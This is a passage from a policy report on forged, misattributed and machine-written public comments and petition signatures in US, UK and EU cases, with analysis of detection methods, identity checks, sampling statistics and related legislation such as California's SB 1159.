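The article concludes that such floods are not a crisis for federal rulemaking, and its authors know of no evidence of widespread harm to particular rules. This is probably right for the FCC, since the chairman had proposed the repeal before the comments arrived. The conclusion is less reassuring for a local board whose members are undecided and rarely hear from anyone.

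### What three denials out of five can show

In 2025, the South Coast air district's board received more than 20,000 emails opposing its gas heater rules. Most items on its agenda draw fewer than ten comments.

A public affairs consultant, Matt Klink, had hired CiviClick, a firm that sells software for advocacy campaigns. Klink is also a partner at a lobbying firm whose clients include Sempra, the parent company of the region's gas utility, but he has not said who paid for the campaign. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, said the firm had contacted more than half a million people from its database of advocates, according to *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, Government Technology's reprint of the *Los Angeles Times* investigation. If 4% of them had agreed to send a message, that would account for all 20,000. In that case, the flood was an ordinary mass comment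 campaign with consenting senders.

Takemura reports two details that raise doubts about whether real people sent the emails, though neither proves much. Several emails under different names came from a single CiviClick address, but a platform that sends messages for its users might well use one address. One email thanked the district's executive officer for opposing a rule his own staff had written, but real people often sign letters without reading them closely.

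The three people who told staff that they knew nothing of their emails are better evidence, but there are very few of them. Two others confirmed theirs. Suppose that the five who replied were a random sample of all the senders, and that a share *p* of the senders would deny writing. The chance of at least three denials among five replies is then

10*p*³(1 − *p*)² + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*) + *p*⁵

This probability is 2.5% when *p* is about 15%, so three denials would be surprising if the share were much lower. The same reasoning applied to high shares gives an upper limit of about 95%, so the 95% confidence interval runs from 15% to 95%, or 3,000 to 19,000 of the emails. Sixty denials among a hundred replies would have narrowed it to between about 50% and 70%.

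The interval also doesn't account for the 167 people who didn't reply. The share of people contacted who were misattributed could be anywhere from 1.7%, if all 167 had agreed to the emails, to 98.8%, if none had. Somebody who finds a forged letter in their name may be more likely to reply, or may take the agency's message for a scam and not reply. Staff may also have picked names that already looked suspicious. The district itself said, correctly, that it couldn't draw a definitive conclusion about the whole batch.

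No one has established that AI wrote the emails. The headline of the reprinted investigation calls them "AI-generated", but its text says it isn't clear how the campaign used AI. Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI* reports that the district's staff examined language patterns and metadata and did not conclude that AI wrote the emails. CiviClick advertises AI tools for personalising messages, but Clevinger denies using them in this campaign.

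It is also uncertain whether the emails decided the 7 to 5 vote. Agency insiders thought the emails almost certainly influenced it. But Klink says almost 40 local governments and almost 100 business and community groups also opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to challenge any ban or penalty on gas appliances in court. One changed vote would have made it 6 to 6, so a small influence could have been enough.

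### Private emails in the Bay Area

The Bay Area Air District, which regulates air pollution around San Francisco, faced a similar campaign over its rules to phase out gas water heaters. The campaign used a platform called Speak4. According to CleanTechnica (2026), the platform's user was the Common Sense Coalition, which the Bay Area Council, a business group, had organised.

The emails went straight to board members, so they didn't appear among the public comments. They came to light when a watchdog group obtained 85 of them under California's public records law. The *San Francisco Chronicle* then confirmed that the campaign had sent at least 10 without the consent of the person named. The Sierra Club (2026), an environmental group that supports the rules, quotes one of the people named, Anthony Clewis of San Pablo: "This was forged. I never wrote the letter."

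Ten of 85 is 12%, which is lower than three of five but much more useful, because it is a minimum and doesn't depend on who chose to reply. However, it covers only the emails that the watchdog obtained, and two platforms that work in similar ways may still have behaved differently.

District staff later recommended delaying the rule by a year. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Council didn't say what the money was for. The *Chronicle* had published its findings in March, before that quarter began, so the payment is weak evidence that Chevron financed the emails.

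### Canvassers and internet addresses in New Mexico

Investigators had better records in the newest case than in California. Project Jupiter is a planned $165 billion data center in southern New Mexico meant to serve Oracle and OpenAI. It needs an air quality permit, and the state's Environment Department took comments until July 2026.

Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico residents say their names used without permission*, interviewed three people who had met canvassers in Project Jupiter T-shirts at petrol pumps or outside shops. All three said they had expressed doubts or opposition. The canvassers asked for their email addresses, and the residents soon received messages thanking them for their comments. Each name appeared under the same letter supporting the project. Oracle acknowledged using canvassers but said they were trained to submit comments only for residents who chose to comment.

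The state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, then had his office analyse all 17,419 comments. Bowling (2026), in *New Mexico AG finds ‘substantial share’ of Project Jupiter public comments*, reports three patterns:

- Between 10,000 and 10,600 comments were the same letter in favour. They came from 9,000 internet addresses, most of which sent one comment each. Most gave phone numbers from outside the state, though the form didn't require a number.
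- About 4,700 comments, mostly against, came from only 17 internet addresses, an average of more than 270 each.
- Another 22 carried the names of officials, local governments and organisations, and all came from one computer. Several of the officials said that they had not authorised them.

Torrez wrote that these findings don't establish who was responsible for any comment. The first two patterns have innocent explanations. A campaign group that files its members' letters from its own server would produce thousands of comments from a few internet addresses, and people often keep an old phone number when they move. If the department had relied on those addresses to spot fakes, it would have flagged the opponents' comments and passed most of the supporters' letters, the kind the three residents say they never agreed to.

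People had reported about 42 comments as possibly fraudulent by August, according to News From The States' *New Mexico environment department updates public comment portal following fraud reports* (2026). That is 0.2% of the total, but it includes only cases where people found out. The residents Bowling interviewed found out because the portal sent thank-you emails to their real addresses. They would not have known if the forger had entered different ones.

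### Repeated names in Washington State, and Ohio

Washington's legislature lets people sign in as "pro" or "con" before a hearing without writing anything. In February 2026, a bill to tax millionaires' incomes drew more than 100,000 sign-ins, and opponents said 90% were "con", according to FOX 13 Seattle's *WA lawmakers review duplicate sign-ons on millionaires tax bill*. The radio station KVI reports that the portal asks for details that nobody checks and has a box for users to tick if they are not bots.

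The first allegation of fraud came from a group that supports the tax. Invest in Washington Now's *Millionaires Tax Supporters Say “CON” List Padded With Falsified Names, Identity Impersonations* reported more than 100 confirmed false "con" sign-ins, which the group found in one weekend. The names included a senator who sponsored the bill, a former congressman and the leaders of unions that backed it. These are clear misattributions, and the people named were the most likely to notice them.

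Organisers also counted 37,824 opposition sign-ins that repeated a name, with some names appearing 50 to 100 times. Techdirt's *37,000 Fake AI Comments Mysteriously Oppose Washington State’s Effort* uses this figure but claims much more than the count supports. The sign-ins contained no text, and some may be honest, because two people can share a name and one person can sign in for both a House and a Senate hearing. Even if officials struck all 37,824 from the House total, and opponents' figure of 90% is right, about 52,000 sign-ins would remain against the bill and 10,000 for it.

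In *Legislatures brace for onslaught of AI-generated comments*, Wilson (2026) described this as apparently the first such campaign driven by an AI-backed system. The published signs are repeated names, late hours and rapid submissions, all of which a short script could produce. The Spokesman-Review reported that supporters of the tax didn't say whether they thought the false sign-ins were coordinated. Opponents pointed to the odd hours at which some "pro" sign-ins arrived.

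The sign-ins were a poor measure of public opinion even before anyone faked them. KUOW, Seattle's public radio station, notes that they show how well interest groups can organise their supporters, though some lawmakers mention them.

Less is known about Ohio. *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary by the Society of Environmental Journalists, describes apparently fake comments against renewable energy, some in the names of people who hadn't authorised them and some from people who don't seem to exist. Campaigners complain that state regulators have done little about it, so there is no official count of either kind.

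### One person, 999,999 supporters

Until September 2026, nobody needed names at all to inflate the totals on regulations.gov, the website that most federal agencies use for comments. Anyone who attached a file could state that it contained comments from several people and enter a number from 1 to 999,999. The site added that number to the docket's total. (A docket is the public file for one proposed rule.)

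Haddad and Marcum (2026) tested the site's comment count in *No, There Aren't 500,000 Comments on OMB's Proposed Reg*. On 16 July 2026 they chose a notice about managing wild public land, which showed 310 comments. They submitted one comment with an attachment and entered 999,999 as the number of comments. The next day the notice showed more than a million.

Haddad and Marcum were investigating a rule on federal grants from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Regulations.gov showed about 500,000 comments (496,769 according to AIP, a physics organisation that follows science policy), and news organisations reported this as the public's response. Haddad and Marcum found no sign of a large backlog and guessed that the true number was close to the 50,000 or so that OMB had already posted, but this guess was too low. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and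 Haddad, 2026) gives a later posted total of 164,654, against 496,606 on the counter. The counter therefore showed about three times as many comments as the public could read, but the public interest was real. AIP cites an analysis that found about 95% of the published comments opposed the rule.

Nobody has shown who entered the extra numbers, or whether the gap came from a few large entries or many small ones. To see whether the OMB case was unusual, Marcum and Haddad drew a random sample of 300 proposed rules. For most of them, the totals of comments received and posted were close. The exceptions included a maintenance order for one model of Airbus, which had 656,575 comments received and 4 posted.

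The Environmental Protection Agency posts one representative letter for each mass campaign, so a large gap between comments received and comments posted isn't proof of cheating. For example, the agency received 121,798 comments on a water rule whose comment period closed in October, and posted 2,095.

The General Services Administration, which runs the site, removed the question on 4 September and described the counter more clearly a week later. It didn't correct the old totals, and the test docket still shows more than a million. The question also had an honest use, because an organisation could file one document for thousands of members who had signed it. One reader of the July article had audited the bulk submissions from 2005 to 2020 that were filed as representing more than 99 comments, and found no inflated numbers from established organisations. The reader warned that without the question,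 organisations would tell every member to file separately, and suggested asking for a tax number instead.

### Growth that started before chatbots

Published comments on regulations.gov had been rising long before language models could write them. Marcum and Paine give these averages:

| Years | Published comments per year |
|---|---|
| 2000–2007 | about 46,000 |
| 2008–2015 | about 279,000 |
| 2016–2025 | about 1,520,000 |

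The early figures are less reliable, since agencies joined the site gradually. The growth came from huge organised responses to a small number of dockets, which have become more common, and not from agencies opening more dockets. The FCC runs its own comment system, so its flood isn't in these figures. The 22 million comments it received on one proposal outnumber the 19.8 million in Marcum and Paine's entire collection, which covers more than 62,000 dockets.

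Nobody has checked who sent most of these comments, so we don't know how many were fake. But the totals show that receiving thousands of comments is no longer rare, which makes it hard for officials to notice a flood by its size alone.

### Which scheme would have stopped which flood

| Flood | Kind of sender | What would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|
| FCC, the 19-year-old | Invented | A phone code |
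| FCC, the hired firms | Misattributed | A personhood credential |
| South Coast | Some misattributed, some consenting | A credential, for the misattributed part |
| Bay Area | At least 10 of 85 misattributed | A credential, if it also covered private emails |
| New Mexico, letters in favour | Some misattributed, the rest unknown | A credential, or a cap on vouching |
| Washington | Repeated names, some misattributed | A credential |
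| Ohio | Invented and misattributed, in unknown proportions | A register for the invented, a credential for both |
| regulations.gov counter | No sender behind the extra numbers | None of the schemes |

Even the weakest check, a code sent to a phone, would have stopped the 19-year-old. At the 2025 price of 26 cents per code sent to an American number, 7.7 million verifications would have cost about $2 million. Phone codes would have added $2.2 million to the broadband campaign's $4.2 million, which an industry with billions at stake might have paid. If each comment had required a credential, renting 8.5 million of them at the $25 median price in the marketplace that Mehta studied would have cost more than $210 million. The stolen records that LCX copied would not have helped, because they contained names and addresses but not the private keys on people's phones.

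A smaller flood of comments is much easier to buy. Renting 10,000 credentials would cost $250,000, which is little compared with the cost of a $165 billion data center. But the buyer would have to reach 10,000 people who knew they were selling their names, and any of them could talk to a reporter. The three New Mexico residents sold nothing and thought they were giving an email address to get more information. A credential would have helped them if the phone had shown them the letter and asked them to approve it.

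A rule like Canada's, which lets each person vouch for only one other, would also have stopped canvassers from filing letters in bulk if they had to vouch for the people whose comments they filed. Under Minnesota's limit of eight, 10,000 letters would have required 1,250 canvassers. Such limits would also have stopped a volunteer from helping a care home's residents to comment, unless the state made the same exception for staff that Canada and Minnesota make for voters.

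Network analysis was not possible because the board had no record of friendships, and invitation trees and webs of trust would have shut out nearly every real commenter. Few Californians held a credential in 2025, so requiring one would have excluded the real objections to the cost of new heaters along with any forged ones. Separate totals for comments with and without credentials would not have helped, since almost every comment would have come without one. The closest thing to Ford's gatherings was the board's own meeting on 6 June, which about 250 people attended online or in person.

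A check on the public portal would have missed the Bay Area emails because they went to board members' own inboxes. To apply the check to them, members would have had to send every such message to the portal, including those from constituents who write to them by name and expect an answer.

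## Public comments: what agencies can check and discount

A comment filed under a stolen name can still force an agency to rethink a rule. The Administrative Procedure Act requires federal agencies to consider the "relevant matter presented" in comments, and courts expect them to answer any comment that raises a significant issue. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that advises other agencies on procedure, explains both duties in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021).

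How much the sender matters depends on what the comment offers. If a forger points out that the estimated cost of a heater rule counts the same boilers twice, the agency still has to check its estimate. But even if a million real people write only that they dislike the rule, the agency can adopt it, as long as it explains why.

| What the comment offers | Example | What the agency needs to know about the sender |
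|---|---|---|
| An argument | The estimate counts the same boilers twice | Nothing |
| First-hand experience | A wheelchair user describes a bathroom she can't use | Whether she really uses a wheelchair |
| A preference | "Please reject this rule" | Whether a real person agreed to send it, and only once |

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) has issued nonbinding advice that agencies let people disown a comment filed in their name, even after the comment deadline, and ask to have the comment or their name removed. If an agency relies on such a comment, ACUS advises it to keep an anonymous copy in the docket and mention the comment in the final rule.

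### Why the total still matters

ACUS took no position on how much weight, if any, the number of comments should carry. Three of its senior fellows filed separate statements on the question. Richard Pierce thinks the number should carry no weight. He blames forged, computer-generated and mass comments on the public's mistaken belief that rulemaking is a popular vote. Randolph May points out that both sides of the net neutrality fight spent heavily on comments, as if the higher total would win.

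Nina Mendelson agrees that rulemaking isn't a vote, but notes that many laws require agencies to make value judgements, such as how to weigh mining against recreation on public land. A large number of comments can reveal opposition that an agency has missed. In the early 2000s the Coast Guard planned live-fire zones for weapons practice on the Great Lakes, which it thought were justified and low-risk, but it eventually abandoned them. Mendelson thinks seriously seeking comments would have revealed the public's resistance. She suggests treating a large volume of comments as a reason to investigate, for example by contacting the communities concerned. Fake comments are less likely to mislead an agency that does this than one that only counts comments, because talking to those communities will probably show whether the opposition exists.

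Lawyers have also cited comment totals in court. Under the major questions doctrine, a court can strike down a rule of great economic or political importance if Congress did not clearly authorise it. In litigation over the Clean Power Plan, a rule on power plant emissions, the Trump administration argued that the number of comments was evidence that the doctrine applied. The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Comments and the Major Questions Doctrine* objects that this would reward anyone who inflates the count. An opponent could file fake comments in favour of a rule and then cite the total as a reason to strike it down.

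Local boards have more freedom to respond to volume than federal agencies do, and the press reports totals without knowing where the comments came from. New software may make counting even more tempting, because officials will find a tally harder to ignore when they get one with every docket. Lee (2026), in *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses generative AI to judge whether each commenter supports or opposes a rule, and that the Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments and detect their sentiment.

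### What each check costs

The table gives rough costs for 20,000 comments, about the size of the South Coast flood, based on $40 an hour for staff time, five minutes to read a comment, half an hour to reach a sender, and $2 for an identity check.

| Check | Cost to the agency | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the text | $67,000 | Clumsy fakes | Fluent machine-written text |
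| Removing duplicates | A few days' work | Copies of one letter, forged or not | Reworded copies |
| Confirming by email | Very little | Borrowed names, if the address is the owner's | Invented people with their own mailboxes |
| Sampling 385 senders | $7,700 | The share of borrowed names | Invented people who reply |
| Identity login | $40,000 | Invented people and most borrowed names | People paid to log in |
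| Personhood credential | Little, once residents have one | One person posing as many | Rented credentials |

### Reading for machine-written text

Even before ChatGPT, readers could no longer reliably spot machine-written comments. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, used an early language model to write 1,001 comments on Idaho's plan to change its Medicaid programme. He submitted them through the federal website, where they made up more than half of all the comments, and later withdrew them. People he asked to tell the machine-written comments from real ones were right about half the time, no better than guessing.

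In a larger experiment published in 2023, Cornell political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent more than 7,000 state legislators about 32,000 emails on political issues, some written by people and others by the language model GPT-3. The reply rate was less than two percentage points lower for the GPT-3 emails. The reply rate measures how often offices thought an email worth answering, and doesn't show whether the emails changed any votes.

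Experienced readers can do much better. In 2025 Jenna Russell, Marzena Karpinska and Mohit Iyyer asked five people who often used ChatGPT for writing to judge whether 300 articles were written by AI, and the majority verdict was wrong on only one. However, an article contains far more evidence than a two-sentence comment, and models have improved since. In Zhang and colleagues' 2026 study of surveys, none of the five tests that caught AI agents relied on prose style, but an emailed comment gives agencies little to check besides its prose.

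Even a good detector would make many mistakes on a large docket. Suppose it catches 95% of machine-written comments and wrongly flags 1% of the others. If 5% of 44,821 comments were machine-written, it would correctly flag about 2,130 and wrongly flag about 426, so about one in six flagged comments would have been written by a person.

The bigger problem is that even if a comment is correctly flagged as AI-written, the agency still wouldn't know whether it expresses a real person's view. A taxpayer with poor English may use a chatbot to express a real objection, and a forger may copy a letter that a lobbyist wrote by hand. Detection is more useful for deciding which groups of comments to investigate than for deciding which to throw out.

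### Reworded copies at the IRS

In July 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how the Internal Revenue Service handles comments. GAO's *Tax Regulations* (2026) reports 44,821 comments on a 2023 proposal about digital asset transactions such as cryptocurrency sales, and 29,989 on a tax credit for clean hydrogen. Most tax rules attract far fewer. Of ten proposals GAO picked at random, one had 11,050 comments and the others had at most 129 each.

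Some commenters on the digital asset rule said they had used AI, and others complained that AI-written "spam" would drown out their concerns. Interest groups had given their members templates for the hydrogen comments, which makes duplicates easy to recognise. IRS officials told GAO that AI instead writes a different comment for each person, even when everyone makes the same point, and that they could not identify comments written with AI.

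Duplicate detection still caught some reworded comments. The IRS bought software for lawsuits that groups identical and nearly identical documents, and GAO found that it helped with the digital asset comments. But the IRS had used it for only about five proposed rules. Officials sometimes found it slower than sorting by hand, because they had to upload the comments and set up accounts first. Reading all 44,821 comments at five minutes each would take one person nearly two years of full-time work.

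GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury, which oversees the IRS, rejected the recommendation, saying that its guidelines reflect extensive experience with mass comments and are deliberately flexible. GAO answered that the IRS manual contains no specific guidance on mass comments. When GAO published its findings, it listed all six of its recommendations as open.

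The Treasury has a point, since officials said they had enough staff and that the volume did not substantially delay either rule. But both surges of comments came in 2023 or soon after, when AI agents could not yet do this work without human help. Congress cancelled the digital asset rule in 2025, so the effort had little lasting effect on it.

An agency has to answer each distinct point, so 10,000 reworded versions of one objection need only one answer, once somebody has grouped them. Answering 1,000 different, plausible objections would take much more work. A British service called Objector already scans planning applications, ranks possible grounds for objection and writes the letters. Its customers can be real neighbours with real objections, so identity checks would not reduce the workload.

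Removing duplicates also creates a bad incentive if officials do it before counting commenters. Ten thousand members of a campaign group who sign the same letter would count as one, while a forger who had AI reword the letter 10,000 times would count as 10,000. ACUS avoids this by allowing agencies to post one example of a letter but advising them to include every copy in the total. It also suggests that organisers file one comment with many signatures, but those signatures became harder to include in totals when regulations.gov stopped asking how many comments an attachment contained.

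### Asking the people named

The cheapest way to catch a comment filed in someone else's name is to email that person and count the comment only if they click a link. If New Mexico's thank-you messages had asked people to confirm, the letters in the three residents' names would not have counted. A forger can avoid this check by entering an address he controls, and an AI agent can create an email address and click the link. For the hypothetical developer with 500 fake residents, email addresses would add little to the 30 cents each account already costs.

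Some honest people will miss a confirmation email or take it for a scam. An agency should therefore keep unconfirmed comments in the docket, answer any new points in them, and report them in a separate total.

For comments that have already arrived, the agency can contact a random sample of the people named. The number of replies it needs for a margin of error *e* is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *e*²

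where *p* is the share of people who deny having sent a comment, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The agency doesn't know *p* beforehand, so it uses 0.5, which gives the largest sample. For a margin of 5 percentage points, *n* is 384.2, so the agency needs 385 replies. The size of the flood hardly matters. The 22 million net neutrality comments would also have required 385 replies, and 20,000 comments require 377.

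Getting the replies is much harder than choosing the sample. The South Coast district contacted 172 people, and only five answered. At that rate, it would have had to contact about 13,000 people to get 385 replies, and the people who answered might still have differed from those who didn't. Suppose 60% of those who reply deny sending the comment. The table shows how far the true share among everyone contacted could differ from that figure.

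| Share of people contacted who reply | Lowest possible share of denials | Highest possible share of denials |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3% | 98% |
| 50% | 30% | 80% |
| 90% | 54% | 64% |

An agency learns more by writing to, phoning and visiting 385 people until nearly all have answered than by emailing 13,000 once. If it only wants to know whether any names were used without permission, it can contact far fewer. If 10% of them were, there is a 96% chance that at least one of 30 randomly chosen people will say so.

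The agency should also sample each group of similar comments separately. In New Mexico, one sample of all the comments could have shown that a third of the names were used without permission, but not which side had used them. If nearly everyone in a sample of the 10,000 or so letters in favour of the data center replied and 60% denied sending one, the state could report that between 3,500 and 4,500 were genuine. It still wouldn't know which ones, and would have to answer any relevant point in the letter, though only once.

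Contacting a sample of commenters deters a campaign firm that expects to work for other clients, since one published result could ruin its reputation. It does little to deter somebody who invents commenters, because that person can reply for them.

### Why agencies accept comments without names

An identity login would stop most of these abuses, but it would also stop anonymous comments, which Regulations.gov accepts. California's Brown Act, which governs local public meetings, lets people comment under an alias or without giving their name or address.

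Anonymity protects people from retaliation, for example a refinery worker who knows that the company's emissions figures are wrong, or a tenant who wants stricter inspections of a landlord's buildings. A promise not to post names online may not protect them, because emails to officials can be public records. A landlord could request those emails, as the watchdog group did in the Bay Area.

American courts take the interest in anonymity seriously. In 1995 the Supreme Court struck down Ohio's ban on anonymous campaign leaflets, in a case about Margaret McIntyre, who had handed out leaflets against a school tax. That ruling doesn't settle whether an agency can require names on its own comment form, since somebody who refuses can still publish leaflets. But the comment form is the only place where the agency has a duty to answer, so a refinery worker who stays silent to avoid giving her name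 loses the chance to get an answer as well as a place to publish.

Personhood credentials address part of this objection, because the agency could count the refinery worker once without learning her name. But her evidence is valuable because she works at the refinery, and a credential that proves only personhood would not show that.

The code that prevents double counting could also reveal who wrote a comment. If the agency publishes it beside each comment, an employer who gets hold of the worker's phone could calculate her code and look up what she wrote. The agency could keep the codes private, but then outsiders could not check that it had counted each person only once. For a small consultation on a sensitive subject, keeping the codes private is probably more important than allowing that check.

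Agencies can consider an argument without verifying who submitted it, because its merit doesn't depend on whether it is signed. They need some proof that commenters are real, separate people only when they want to count preferences.

### Federal rules still to come

In 2021 ACUS advised agencies that run their own comment websites to use a test such as reCAPTCHA to check that a commenter is human. It distinguished this from making commenters prove their identity. It also recommended that agencies flag computer-generated comments "to the extent feasible". The IRS now says it has no means of flagging them.

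ACUS has a new project to study how agencies receive, analyse and answer comments, including with AI, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). PRIA's *ACUS Assembly to Debate Four New Recommendations* (2026) lists a request for the public's views on this, due by 28 December 2026. The consultants' work is due to go to the ACUS membership in December 2027 or June 2028, so agencies will have no new advice until then. The project description doesn't mention how much weight comment totals should carry, although all three fellows asked ACUS in 2021 to take up how agencies should treat mass comments.

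The *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (H.R. 9643, 2026), a House bill, would require agencies to verify, "to the greatest extent possible", that a human submitted each electronic comment. Agencies would have to label mass comments and could post one example of each with the number of copies. The bill says that it should not discourage mass comments or affect how agencies consider them. By 22 July 2026 it had reached a House committee meeting.

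Checking that a human submitted a comment would stop a simple script, but it would not show whether that human was the person named. Canvassers who type in other people's names would pass the check. The bill's timetable is also odd because agencies would have one year to adopt a policy on computer-generated comments, while GAO would have two years to recommend how to identify them.

### California's SB 1159

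California has already legislated. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1159 on 30 September 2026, and LegiScan's *CA SB1159* (2026) shows that no legislator voted against it at any stage. Like most California laws, it should take effect on 1 January. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), does four things:

- It says that AI systems, autonomous agents and robots are not "persons" or "members of the public" under the state's laws on public records, open meetings, rulemaking, environmental review and coastal planning.
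- It allows people to use AI for their own dealings with an agency, including as assistive technology, if the "volume and frequency" are reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by one person.
- It forbids anyone to knowingly use AI to pretend that a real person contacted an agency.
- It lets agencies use a "disclosure verification tool" to find out whether AI is present.

*SB 1159 (Cabaldon)* (2026), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, covers the arguments for and against the bill. Supporters, including associations of cities and counties, said automated comments and records requests could overwhelm staff and crowd out residents. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic organisation, wrote that the bill preserves the public's ability to take part in open government.

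The bill's supporters overstated some of their evidence. Its author, Senator Christopher Cabaldon, said AI generated at least 20,000 comments in the South Coast case, but nobody has established that. The associations said that "many" people had disowned their emails, when only three had. But their worry about workload doesn't depend on that case, because one person with an AI agent can now file thousands of records requests.

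Two civil liberties groups opposed the bill. Oakland Privacy argued that officials could tell real comments from fake ones only by prying into the senders' lives. It also noted that thousands of similar emails may be legitimate. The First Amendment Coalition feared an agency could declare somebody an AI and then ignore their comment or records request. It gave the example of a researcher who uses AI to send the same request to agencies across the state. Both groups said agencies could already narrow or refuse overly burdensome requests.

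They made these objections before the legislature amended the bill in June to protect people who use AI for their own participation. The amendment helps a disabled resident who dictates a comment to a chatbot. It may not help the researcher, since hundreds of requests in a day are not ordinary participation for most people. The section on state rulemaking still contains no test officials could use to tell a person from a machine, and no way to appeal a wrong decision.

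The tool that the law lets agencies use won't help much either. It comes from California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large AI companies to offer a free way to check whether their own systems made a piece of content. The committee says the Act covers images, audio and video, so an agency might use such a tool on a video message from a supposed resident, but not on an emailed letter.

The ban on impersonation is the most useful part, but the section that contains it sets no penalty, and the ban applies only when somebody uses AI to impersonate. The firm that copied stolen names for the net neutrality campaign could have used an ordinary database without violating this section. In the South Coast case, a prosecutor would first have had to prove that the campaign used AI. A ban on knowingly filing a comment in somebody else's name without consent, by any method, would have covered both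 cases.

The committee was unsure what the rest of the bill would change, because no agency was treating AI systems as people. The limit on volume and frequency may matter most, but agencies that also adopt personhood credentials will find it hard to enforce across consultations, because the credentials prevent them from linking one person's comments in different places.

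## Petitions: signatures, sponsors and identity checks

A regulator who receives 10,000 copies of a letter can answer them all at once and ignore the total. Officials who receive a petition have less freedom, because the rules fix in advance what happens when a petition reaches a given number of signatures. The British Parliament considers a petition for debate at 100,000 signatures, the European Commission has to reply at a million, and a Republican candidate for governor of Michigan gets a place on the primary ballot at 15,000. One more signature can decide the outcome, though it contains no argument for officials to judge.

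Petitions are also cheaper to fake. A fake resident in a consultation may have to post plausibly for months, but a fake signer acts once and leaves. AI agents therefore change less here than they do for comments, since an ordinary script could already fill in the form. If a petition needs *T* signatures and has *R* real ones, and officials find and remove a share *d* of the fakes, an attacker needs

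*n* = (*T* − *R*) / (1 − *d*)

fakes. A petition with 80,000 real signatures would need 20,000 fakes to reach 100,000, or 200,000 if officials removed nine in ten.

### An email address and a postcode

British citizens and UK residents can start a petition on the UK Parliament's website. Under Parliament's *Rules for e-petitions*, at least five other people must sign it before staff check the text and publish it. According to w4mp, a site for people who work for MPs, signers give a name, an address and an email address that can be verified, and the software rejects duplicates. It doesn't check signers against the electoral register. The postcode only shows where signers say they live, and anybody can find a valid one.

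The government answers petitions that reach 10,000 signatures. Voting Counts' *How do Petitions work?* quotes Parliament as saying that those that reach 100,000 are "almost always debated". A debate doesn't oblige the government to do anything.

In June 2016, a petition for a second referendum on leaving the European Union passed three million signatures within days. IBTimes UK's *EU referendum petition trolled by 4chan pranksters* (2016) describes automated signing by users of the message board 4chan. Tens of thousands of signatures listed Vatican City as their location, though it has fewer than a thousand residents. MPs opened an investigation, and City AM's *Petition signatures quickly removed after fraud investigation* reports that officials removed the fakes within hours. Parliament later gave the number of fake signatures as 77,000, in a note rejecting another petition that asked for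 an authenticity check.

That was about 2.5% of the signatures at the time, but it counts only the fakes that somebody noticed. 77,000 fake signatures with addresses in Leeds and Bristol would have been much harder to detect. The fakes did not affect whether the petition reached the threshold, because it had about thirty times the signatures it needed. Helen Jones, who chaired the petitions committee, warned the people adding them that they were undermining the cause they pretended to support, which may have been what some of them wanted. The person who wrote the rejected petition already suspected that people were signing repeatedly and that foreigners were using British postcodes.

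A stricter check would favour one side on some subjects. In autumn 2025, a petition against a national digital identity scheme collected nearly three million signatures on the same site. If Parliament had required a digital identity to sign, opponents of the scheme would have had to use the kind of identity they were objecting to.

### From 1,448,270 signatures to 1,294,188

The European Citizens' Initiative lets EU citizens ask the European Commission to propose a law. Under *Regulation (EU) 2019/788 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2019), at least seven organisers living in seven different member states have a year to collect a million signatures. They must also reach a national minimum, which ranges from 4,320 in Malta to 69,120 in Germany, in at least seven countries.

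Signers give more personal details than they do in Britain. The European Commission's *Summary of the rules* shows that 18 EU countries ask for a name and an identity number, and the other nine ask for a name, address and date of birth. Each country then has three months to check its own citizens' signatures. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2023)787* (2023), a copy of the Commission's review, reports that 14 countries checked every signature and 11 checked a random sample, mostly against population registers. Signatures were most often rejected because missing or incorrect details made the signer impossible to identify, and next most often because they were repeats.

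The "Stop Destroying Videogames" petition asks for a law to keep publishers from making games unplayable after support ends. It collected 350,000 signatures in its first month in 2024 but only 10,000 in the next, according to the European Citizens' Initiative Forum's *How the 'Stop Destroying Videogames' ECI went viral* (2025). It passed a million in early July 2025, four weeks before the deadline.

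That week its founder, Ross Scott, told PC Gamer that he had received screenshots of people on 4chan and Discord discussing fake signatures. PC Gamer's *Stop Killing Games surges past its goals* reports his guess that only 600,000 or 700,000 signatures were genuine. Officials would remove any fakes later, but Scott feared that supporters would see the target reached and not sign. The organisers kept collecting signatures and aimed for 1.4 million to leave a margin.

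The table shows the number of signatures at each stage of the checks. The figures come from PC Gamer's *Final count for Stop Killing Games petition verifies 1.3 million* and the European Commission's announcement (2026).

| Stage | Signatures |
|---|---|
| Collected by 31 July 2025 | 1,448,270 |
| Rejected by national authorities | 154,082 (10.6%) |
| Certified by January 2026 | 1,294,188 |
| Countries above their minimum | 24 of 27 |

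Scott's guess implied at least 300,000 fakes by early July. The authorities rejected about half that many signatures from the whole year, and many of those were probably honest mistakes. Moritz Katzner, a volunteer for the campaign, said that the best initiatives normally lose 10% to 15% of their signatures and that some lose 20% to 25%. An earlier initiative on food labelling failed at verification because it reached the minimum number of signatures in fewer than seven countries.

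But certification shows only that the details match a citizen who hasn't already signed, and a forger with a stolen list of names, addresses and birth dates could supply those details. Nobody has to confirm the signature with the citizen. Giving an email address is optional, and authorities destroy the forms within months. If somebody had signed in the name of Ines, the nurse in the earlier example, she would probably find out only if she tried to sign herself.

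### Whether identity checks kill petitions

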